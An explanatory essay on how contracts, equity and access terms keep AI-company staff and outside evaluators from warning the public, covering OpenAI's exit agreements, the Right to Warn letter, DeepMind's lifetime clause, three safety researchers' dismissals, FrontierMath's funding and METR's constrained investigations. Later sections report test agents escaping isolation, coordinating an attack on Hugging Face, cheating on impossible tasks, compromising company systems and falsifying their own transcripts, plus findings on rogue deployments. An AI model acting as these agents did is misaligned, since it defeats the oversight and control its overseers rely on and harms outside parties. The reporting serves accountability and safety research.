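Even a working canary conveys very little. When Reddit's disappeared, Schneier assumed in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died* (2016) that the company had received a letter. But he noted that such a letter can concern one user or millions, and he couldn't think of anything useful to do with the information. An evaluator's canary would have the same weakness. Ines's employer could state every quarter that no company had blocked one of its reports. If the statement disappeared, the public would learn that some company had blocked a report, but not that a model helped people make pathogens.

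### The canaries for former OpenAI staff

In 2024, after the press revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, a post called *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to adapt the idea to people. It listed former employees and estimated that more than 500 of them might have signed one. Only five had said publicly that OpenAI had since released them. The list included senior people at the American and British AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research, and the post argued that it was hard to trust someone to evaluate or regulate AI who was legally barred from criticising a leading AI company.

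The post asked former employees with no non-disparagement obligation to say so, in a comment or by email, and promised to update the list. Unlike a warrant canary, this required no earlier statement from anyone. One commenter explained that if Bob and Joe say they are free of the obligation, Alice's silence becomes more noticeable.

Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service responded that they had never signed. Beth Barnes, who led research at METR, said OpenAI had recently released her. The post removed all four from its examples of people who might be bound. According to a footnote, seven people in total had publicly said that the terms did not apply to them.

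How much outsiders can learn from Alice's silence depends on what share of the free people say they are free. Suppose outsiders think half the people on the list are still bound. If nine in ten free people respond, the chance that a silent person is bound rises from 50% to 91%. If one in fifty responds, it rises to 50.5%.

The comments suggest that the response was closer to one in fifty. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had exposed the agreements, wrote that she was quite confident OpenAI had released most people. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the releases all told her later that they were free, and many others confirmed the same. The overwhelming majority of people who received a release email had made no immediate public comment. She made an exception for cases in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, which probably included Anthropic's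 leaders who had come from OpenAI. Piper's private information gives an unusual chance to check an inference from silence, although she might not have heard from everyone who was still bound. Those on the post's side of the discussion remained uneasy that people in evaluation and policy jobs had not spoken up.

Former employees had ordinary reasons for not responding. Some were still deciding what to say or didn't want to be part of a public controversy. Others didn't want to criticise OpenAI, so they didn't think their own status mattered much. One, however, didn't think he could announce his release, because OpenAI's email had released him from the promise not to criticise the company but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret. He asked the company for permission, which it gave, and wondered whether others were staying quiet for the same reason.

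Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed one of the agreements, thought the post exaggerated their effect on evaluators and regulators. He argued that people in those jobs already avoid publicly criticising particular companies because they don't want to look partisan. He wanted clear evidence that an agreement had affected someone's decisions before anyone accused them of a breach of trust. Another commenter asked how anyone could get such evidence, since a person obeying the agreement looks the same as a person with no complaints. One suggestion was to look for cases in which someone made a bland statement about OpenAI and later turned out to have known something bad that only the non-disparagement clause had kept her from saying. That test is fair to the individual, but it works only after the secret has come out.

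A commenter also objected that warrant canaries rely on limits to what the American government can force people to say, and those limits may not apply to private contracts. A company that anticipated canaries might require departing staff to deny having signed anything. The commenter doubted that OpenAI would succeed in suing someone for failing to lie, but thought future agreements could weaken the method.

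The most damaging objection came in a comment that appears to be by Barnes. She wrote that many researchers and company staff, including her, had felt unable to share their criticisms beyond a few trusted people. She thought the main cause was ordinary confidentiality agreements, because they already cover anything a person has seen inside the company. The second was the companies' informal powers, such as becoming less keen to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. The third was the wish to be a neutral expert instead of a campaigner. She couldn't recall the threat of financial penalties affecting her decisions, though she had wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that companies would trust her with confidential information.

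If she is right, the canaries covered promises not to criticise when they should have covered promises of confidentiality. A former employee could truthfully declare that they were free to criticise OpenAI while an NDA still kept them from mentioning the one test result that worried them. Outsiders who took this to mean that the employee could speak freely would find the employee's silence more reassuring than they should.

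Barnes preferred an idea from Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. A company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to stop development at a given level of capability until it had a particular safeguard. Employees could anonymously attach corrections, which the company would have to display next to the statement. If employees trusted that nobody could trace a correction to its author, an uncorrected promise would be real evidence, because s would be high for that claim.

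## How contracts and equity keep employees from speaking

Barnes could not recall the threat of a financial penalty affecting her decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in spring 2024, had to decide whether to give up about 85% of his family's net worth in order to stay free to criticise the company.

### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

Kokotajlo had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined OpenAI, and the company gave departing employees a second agreement to sign. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, lists the terms that the news site Vox uncovered. Departing employees promised never to criticise OpenAI publicly, do anything that might harm its finances or reputation, or reveal the agreement's terms or existence. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke a promise, could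 lose their vested equity, which might be worth millions of dollars.

An ordinary severance deal offers extra money in return for such promises. OpenAI instead threatened to take away pay that people had already earned, and its exit papers appear to have included this threat since 2017.

Signing was understandable. Most people who leave a job have no accusation in mind, and even Kokotajlo wrote that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say. Suppose an employee holds $1.7 million in vested equity, the low end of press estimates for Kokotajlo's, and sees only a 10% chance that the company would cancel it if she refused to sign. Refusing then costs her $170,000 on average. In return, she keeps the freedom to make a criticism that she hasn't thought of yet and that would mostly benefit other people.

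The secrecy clause helped keep the terms in place. A former employee who had signed could not tell her old colleagues what to expect, so they could not bargain over the terms when they joined or compare notes before they left. The blogger thezvi, quoted by AIWI, wrote that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed and so could not talk about it. A few people may have refused quietly without anyone outside noticing.

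Kokotajlo had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mainly forecasting. In April 2024 he announced on the forum LessWrong that he had resigned because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. He did not mention the exit agreement until 11 May, when he confirmed in a comment that he had refused to sign it and said how much equity this had cost him. He added that his original confidentiality agreement still applied. So he could call OpenAI reckless, but he couldn't reveal any confidential facts behind that judgment.

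Vox published Kelsey Piper's investigation on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day Altman announced that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known that the papers allowed it. Vox then reported evidence that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had known of the provision and approved it.

OpenAI also told former staff in a memo that it had never cancelled any vested units and never would, whether or not the person had signed. If that is true, the threat kept people quiet for years without the company ever carrying it out. OpenAI promised to drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from it, except where the ban was mutual. It did not lift the ordinary duty of confidentiality.

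The threat had lasted about seven years. Altman dropped it a day after the public learned of it, and only because publicity forced him to. As AIWI reports, the legal site Lawfare pointed out that the law still allowed OpenAI, or any other frontier AI company, to propose the same terms again.

### Similar terms at other companies

Anthropic's standard severance agreements had non-disparagement terms. When people began discussing these publicly in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said that it would not enforce the old terms and that anyone who had signed them was free to say so. Elsewhere, AIWI describes a narrower promise, which covers employees who raise safety concerns. The difference would matter to a former employee who wanted to criticise the company's lobbying, for example. AIWI does not report that Anthropic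 put vested equity at risk.

Much less is known about the others. The AI Safety Index, a scorecard from the campaign group FLI, rates companies on whether they have said publicly that their agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety problems. In the January 2026 edition, according to AIWI, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 and OpenAI and Google scored 7. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0.

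A company that scores zero has published no such assurance, but its contracts might still be harmless. A high score can also mislead, as Google got its 7 while some of its British researchers had contracts that banned them for life from criticising the company.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the Vox article, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quoted their claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signatories argued that companies have only weak duties to tell governments what they know about the risks, and no duty to tell anyone else. Whistleblower Network News' *open letter from openai employees highlights concerns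 around oversight and whistleblower protections* quoted their conclusion that employees of these companies were therefore "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

They asked AI companies for four things, which Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, summarised:

- to make and enforce no agreement that stops former employees from criticising the company
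- to create a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board and with regulators
- to support a culture of open criticism, so long as trade secrets stay protected
- not to retaliate against employees who go public after the official channels have failed

Eleven of the thirteen signers worked or had worked at OpenAI. Five former employees gave their names: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six, four current and two former employees, signed anonymously. The remaining two signers were Ramana Kumar, who had left DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Three prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter from outside.

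One objection is that open criticism can give away trade secrets. The signatories accepted this when they asked for a culture of criticism, but their request about retaliation is harder to reconcile with it, because that request also covers confidential information about risks. Suppose an employee believes that a new training method makes a model's reasoning impossible to check. To explain why, she may have to describe the method, which could be the company's most valuable secret. She would also decide for herself whether the official channels had failed, and she could be wrong about that or about the danger.

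This is a good reason for a company to resist public disclosure, but a weak reason to refuse an anonymous channel, since a board member or regulator can hear a secret without publishing it. It does not justify forbidding criticism based on public facts, which OpenAI's old exit papers prohibited.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also criticized the letter as vague, because the signatories accused the company of recklessness without offering many details. They could reply that their confidentiality agreements kept the details out. But people with no details could say the same, so readers could learn from the letter that insiders were worried without learning whether they were right.

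OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety committee. Google did not respond to requests for comment. A month later, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the US securities regulator about the company's NDAs.

The people who signed by name seem to have done fairly well since. Nanda still works at DeepMind, where he leads a team that studies the inner workings of AI models. Saunders, who testified before the US Senate, now works at Anthropic, as does Ziegler, and Hilton runs a research centre. This is mild evidence that a public warning doesn't have to end a career in AI, but it comes from a handful of people who were confident enough to sign, and nearly all of them had already left the company they were criticising.

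### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

The same kind of promise came to light in Britain two years later. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned from Google DeepMind because Google was doing more and more work for the armed forces of the United States and Israel. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* quotes her as saying that her contract in principle barred her from criticising the company "for the duration of my life". She had worked there for three years and broke the restriction because she thought the public should know, according to Glavcom's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ*.

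The same day, Andreas Kirsch posted the clause online from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had quit earlier that month, also over military work. He wrote that the clause forbade any criticism forever and made no exception for protected disclosures. He said he had raised this with the company in September through a formal protected disclosure and that nothing had changed.

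Liguori's interview prompted some DeepMind staff to check their own contracts, and several found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji that read "1984", after George Orwell's novel. Two current employees spoke to The Washington Post but asked not to be named. The newspaper also reviewed one of the contracts.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires, including "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". New employees may therefore criticise Google after they leave, but their contracts can still forbid it while they work there. Google did not change existing contracts or say whether it would. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn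 Public About Risks* reports that current staff want those contracts amended.

Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) argued that a company's promise not to apply a clause is not the same as removing it from a signed contract. Google's management could later change its mind, and an employee deciding whether to speak ten years later would have to guess whether it had. The clause could also keep employees quiet without any threat. Barnes said she had wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements, and someone who feels the same way might stay quiet even after the company had promised not to sue.

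British law already voids such a clause insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure, so the ban may always have been partly unenforceable. One employee told the Post that its purpose must then be "to basically intimidate people". Google says it does not enforce such restrictions on former staff, so it could answer that it has never used the clause that way. It could also say that employees can take concerns to senior leaders. But the law protects only disclosures about certain kinds of wrongdoing and danger, so an objection to a military contract that breaks no law might well be unprotected. Liguori's objection could be of that kind.

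Spider's Web noted that criticising an employer does not make an employee impartial. She may misjudge a risk, lack the business context or dislike a decision that the company was entitled to make. The same is true of critics outside the company, and Google has no contract that stops them from speaking.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also discourage warnings without any clause about criticism, if its staff believe they could be fired for talking to the wrong people. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

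All three had been prominent in safety debates inside the company. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper, with Wang as a co-author, arguing that companies should keep AI models' written reasoning readable so that researchers can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Wang also coined the term "pacing" for slowing down AI development, which 394 OpenAI employees later supported in a petition. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

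On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI began an inquiry into the leak. A Wall Street Journal investigation, also published by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes what happened next. Security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to an outside researcher whom OpenAI suspected of leaking. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help read the records of the attack. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

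The table lists the reason each of them says OpenAI gave, with the replies from both sides. It draws on the Journal's investigation and NPR's report, which KJZZ published as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | Staff had no approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason |
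| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to talk to the outside researcher and removed company secrets first | As for Korbak |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked | The access itself was not the problem |

OpenAI has given no fuller account of what the three researchers did. In a statement printed in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The leaders denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said the company generally keeps employment matters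 private. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's safety committees and published it on 8 October. They denied being the source for The Information's article and said it had damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on keeping models' reasoning readable. The outside researcher also denied leaking to reporters. The three wrote that they did not believe they had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs, and that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". An honest researcher could have broken a rule under those conditions, particularly one that had not yet been settled.

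Korbak believes he lost his job because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. Nothing public proves this. At OpenAI, 394 people had signed a call for slower development, so signing alone doesn't explain why these three were fired, but they had done more than sign. Korbak had pressed colleagues to give METR more access, while a vice-president wanted to be sure that outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property. Balesni sounded less certain about the motive. In a post quoted by The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he wrote that part of him wished it was just a badly run investigation after an exhausting summer.

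Outsiders still don't know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, who received it, or whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs. The disappearing messages make this harder to settle, because the three may no longer be able to show what they wrote. Korbak called such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but a leaker would use them too.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, wrote that the known facts fit anything from a pretext to an offence that any company would have to punish. He reported that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. In April 2024 the company had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires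 Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* recalled. OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner exactly what he was supposed to have done, and in thezvi's view this made the company look worse. A company that drew that lesson would say less the next time, even if it had better grounds.

### What colleagues may have learned

The three say the dismissals have frightened their former colleagues. Korbak told the Journal that these colleagues were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Balesni wrote in a post that colleagues worried OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages, according to a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. Wang feared that employees would not dare tell auditors what was really going on.

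These reports come second-hand from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff. The fear is still plausible, whether or not the dismissals were fair. An employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders, but not which contact, has good reason to avoid all of it. Without discussing the three cases, OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, as the three asked in their letter.

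Some employees still spoke out after the dismissals. In November Axios reported warnings from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI that unreleased models were too dangerous to release. It cited more than two dozen sources, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Some described tests in which the systems had become difficult or impossible to control. Axios did not name the employees, so they may have been as afraid as Balesni said and spoken anyway. Readers can't ask anonymous sources which model they meant or how they know.

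On the day the story broke, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams. By 29 October he was using the more cautious phrase "apparent whistleblowers", in a letter to Altman that nineteen other House Democrats joined. They asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the letter contained eleven sets of questions and gave the company until 13 November to answer.

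In the same letter, the lawmakers cited a New York Times account of a warning that stayed inside the company. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, the employees were free to raise the problem internally, but doing so made no difference, so their i in the earlier model was low. They could have warned outsiders only by risking their jobs.

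In November, after OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside assessors, all three former researchers objected that the terms made it easy for the company to hide things, according to thezvi. Balesni wrote that in his last week he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate at all, given Altman's public promise, nobody had a good answer.

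### Evidence on equity and NDAs

These cases show how contracts and money could silence people, but not how often they do. Research on other industries gives some idea.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, found that while American companies were misreporting their finances, they granted ordinary employees more stock options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) than similar companies did, and more than they themselves granted in other years. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid allegations from whistleblowers.

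A stock option can give an employee a strong reason to keep quiet, even if no contract clause requires her to. Suppose a share trades at $100 and her option lets her buy it for $90, so using the option today would earn her $10. If her warning cut the share price by 5%, she would earn only $5, half as much.

The study cannot prove that options kept employees quiet, because companies were not randomly assigned their pay policies. A company that is inflating its profits may grant options because it is short of cash, or because its overpriced shares make options look attractive to staff. The recorded allegations also exclude warnings that people made privately.

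Employees at AI companies probably have the same incentive to stay quiet, since many hold equity worth far more than their salary. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, and fell below their original offer price in premarket trading on the day Axios published its warnings. The fall may have had other causes, but an employee with shares would have noticed it. Removing the threat to cancel vested equity does not protect employees from this kind of loss.

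There are two reasons to expect a weaker effect than in the study. Exposing a financial fraud usually hurts the share price immediately, whereas investors might ignore a warning about a model, or even take it as a sign that the model is powerful. An employee with a large stake also loses if the company causes a disaster, so equity gives her a reason to get a fault fixed quietly. That would make her more useful inside the company but no more likely to warn the public.

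The best evidence on NDAs comes from California, New Jersey and Illinois, which restricted the use of NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as sexual harassment. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr compared workers' reviews of their employers on the website Glassdoor in these states with reviews from places where the law had not changed. They found that workers disclosed more negative information about their employers after the laws took effect. This is stronger evidence of cause than the options study, because the workers did not choose when their state changed its law.

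It applies less to dangerous AI models. A researcher who describes an unpublished test result is easy to identify, whereas an anonymous Glassdoor reviewer or a pilot who reports to NASA is one of thousands. The state laws also dealt with unlawful conduct, but releasing a risky model may not break any law. A company could still claim the details as trade secrets.

The study bears more directly on the DeepMind dispute, where the question is whether people speak more freely once a restriction is formally removed. Its results suggest that some do, which supports the employees who want Google to rewrite their contracts. Google's changes could test this further. Its newer British staff will be free to criticise the company after they leave, while longer-serving colleagues will have only its promise not to enforce the ban on such criticism. If the newer group spoke more often, after allowing for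 differences in seniority and in what each group knew, the wording of the old contracts would be a likely reason.

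## How AI companies shape what outside evaluators publish

An outside evaluator usually owns no shares in the company she tests, and the company can't fire her. But she needs access to its models, records and staff, so the company can affect what she publishes by choosing what she investigates, reviewing her draft, limiting her time on site or not inviting her back.

METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude entirely under NDAs. It had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to affect the decision to release. METR later said that, for these reasons, the work should not be called an audit.

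METR's access was limited too. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks), and it never tested the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The dangerous behaviour METR was looking for might depend on both abilities. OpenAI described these limits in the document it published with the model, so readers could give the tests less weight. But if METR had found something alarming and OpenAI had left it out, METR would have had no right to tell readers. Some people still took METR for an auditor, which is why it published its explanation.

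### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

A company's right to approve disclosures can also hide who is paying the evaluator. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch kept the problems private, which people understood as a way to stop AI companies from training on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its model o3, which scored just over 25% on the benchmark. A new version of Epoch's paper, dated the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support.

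Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later described the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still setting aside for independent tests.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew none of this. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a complaint posted on the LessWrong forum by someone who had worked on the project, said the mathematicians had signed NDAs and been told not to email about the problems or use online editing tools. They took these precautions against leaks while OpenAI had access to most of their work.

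Epoch has given two accounts of what its contract forbade. In reply to the complaint, its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing where the money came from and that OpenAI had access to the data. Epoch's official statement says it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3. But the statement also says the contract never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some contributors this, without naming the company, but not systematically.

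If the official statement is right, the contract explains why contributors weren't told OpenAI's name, but not why many of them were told nothing. Someone unsure what a confidentiality agreement allows can always avoid breaching it by saying less than it permits.

Besiroglu apologised and said that Epoch should have refused any contract that prevented it from informing its contributors. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. It also accepted another commission from OpenAI for harder problems.

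Opinions differed on how much the secrecy mattered. Fortune (2025) treated it as a problem for the credibility of o3's score, which OpenAI had measured itself. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but said Epoch had not yet verified it. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, but one contributor doubted that a written promise would help, since outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept it. Some readers who objected to OpenAI's access thought the late disclosure of the funding was fairly minor. Epoch remained free to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but for about six weeks the contract hid a fact that readers needed to judge them.

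One reader suggested something similar to a warrant canary. People could ask Epoch whether it had any undisclosed funders, and Epoch could answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply".

### Choosing the questions

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began communicating. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

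OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. On 29 July the parties agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them for anything besides testing
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, in what order
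- how they reasoned about it
- whether they tried to conceal it
- how far they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour

The first six questions closely resemble the ideas METR had already published about what an investigation like this should cover. OpenAI asked for the seventh. Three topics from METR's earlier list are missing: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour.

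The seventh question was reasonable, and METR answered that the test had contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. But the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators therefore couldn't assess how much of the blame belonged to the safeguards.

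OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It had said in a public talk that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. Both fell outside the investigation. OpenAI explained the end date by saying that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July, which fits Hugging Face's account and METR's analysis. The start date was supposedly when a model first gained administrator access to a particular internal system, but METR had no mandate to check that.

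A company may not need to censor a report if it limits what the report covers. Every answer in the report can be accurate, and a redaction statement will not cover evidence that the evaluators were not allowed to look for. METR reduced this problem by listing what it had not investigated. It could do so because OpenAI had agreed at the outset to let it describe the scope and terms in outline. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, the terms themselves were confidential.

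Critics thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, and they wanted someone to investigate the agents' break-in at OpenAI as well. A narrow scope is easier to defend when three people have a few days to do the work, but less so if OpenAI never lets independent investigators answer the remaining questions.

### Reviewing the draft

By 2026 METR had obtained better terms than it had for GPT-4. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and those models' written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start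 a small one, but couldn't make it very resistant to the companies' countermeasures.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use in the public report, and METR wrote that report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. No company had the right to approve the public report.

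But until a company had approved some of its non-public information for the report, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not tell the public that it had. Readers therefore know that four companies finished the exercise, but not whether any others started it and withdrew.

Letting companies withdraw silently could mislead readers. Suppose six companies join and three of them have a serious problem. If two of those three leave silently, the report will cover four companies, only one of which has the problem. Readers would think that a quarter of companies are affected, when the true figure is half. The option to leave can also give a company influence over the evaluator without the company mentioning it, because an evaluator who contests too many of its early requests may lose the company.

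METR says it offered the silent exit partly to maintain good relations with the companies. Without it, one or more of the four companies might not have joined, and the public might have learned less from a report on only three. The drawback could have been smaller if METR had kept the option but stated how many companies used it, although with so few frontier AI companies, readers might have guessed which ones.

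The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction in the report only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits this judgement was subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not note these redactions individually.

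The redaction statement at the top of the report therefore assures readers only that, apart from the redactions the report mentions, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. They may have removed details important to other people's conclusions. A regulator comparing how closely two companies monitor their agents, for example, might need exactly the details that METR could do without. The statement is still useful because METR puts its reputation behind it. If someone later leaked a missing passage that undermined the conclusions, readers would know that METR had misjudged the redaction or misled them.

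OpenAI had similar rights in the Hugging Face investigation. It could redact any non-public information except the outline of the scope and terms. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction, and METR's redaction statement covered any important ones where they could not agree. For example, according to a note in the report, OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model involved in the attack.

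METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with special brackets. A paraphrase is weaker evidence than a quotation of what an agent was trying to do. If METR writes that an agent thought an action might be unethical, readers can't see how seriously the agent seemed to take the thought. METR was also sometimes unsure what the original passage meant.

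OpenAI's feedback covered more than confidential information. METR says that in response it made corrections and also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A company knows its own systems and can catch real mistakes, so evaluators have good reason to consider such comments. But the redaction statement does not cover these changes. Readers can see that a passage is missing if METR marks it, but without the earlier drafts they can't see whether METR replaced a harsher word, or tell how many edits made the report more accurate and how many only made it milder.

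METR submitted six versions of its report between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI sent back feedback, redactions or edits four times. METR's final report and OpenAI's own report both came out on 26 August. OpenAI had used METR's investigation in writing its report and could prepare an answer to anything METR said. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it couldn't check or respond to OpenAI's claims until then.

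### Time on site

OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days, but they ended up with six days over three visits. The table shows how much they would have missed without the second and third visits. A transcript here is the record of one agent's actions and reasoning.

| Visit | Records METR had | What METR could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first and 285 by the end, plus the full set of messages late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
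| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts, with more time to analyse them | A much better account, but based on a minority of the agents' activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | An account based on roughly 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |

METR didn't learn until its third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report written after the planned two days would have left this out even without any redaction.

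OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits. It gathered new data when METR asked, let METR talk to its researchers and allowed it to run far more analysis than usual. On 3 August METR proposed a much fuller set of records, but said it could manage with the existing ones if it was free to describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the smaller set because the larger one would take a long time to assemble. Less than two weeks later, it supplied most of what METR had requested in a revised proposal. OpenAI probably would not have done this if it wanted to deprive the investigation of information. Still, OpenAI decided each time whether the investigators could return, and if it had refused, METR could only have published its doubts.

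Even in six days, the three investigators would each have had to read about 70 transcripts a day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. METR warns that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. It found no sign that they had lied but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

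The investigators also had to leave the raw records at OpenAI. They did much of their writing elsewhere, and the report marks several details that they couldn't confirm once they had left.

On another project, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. That one person had more than three times as many days as the whole team had to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

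### The next invitation

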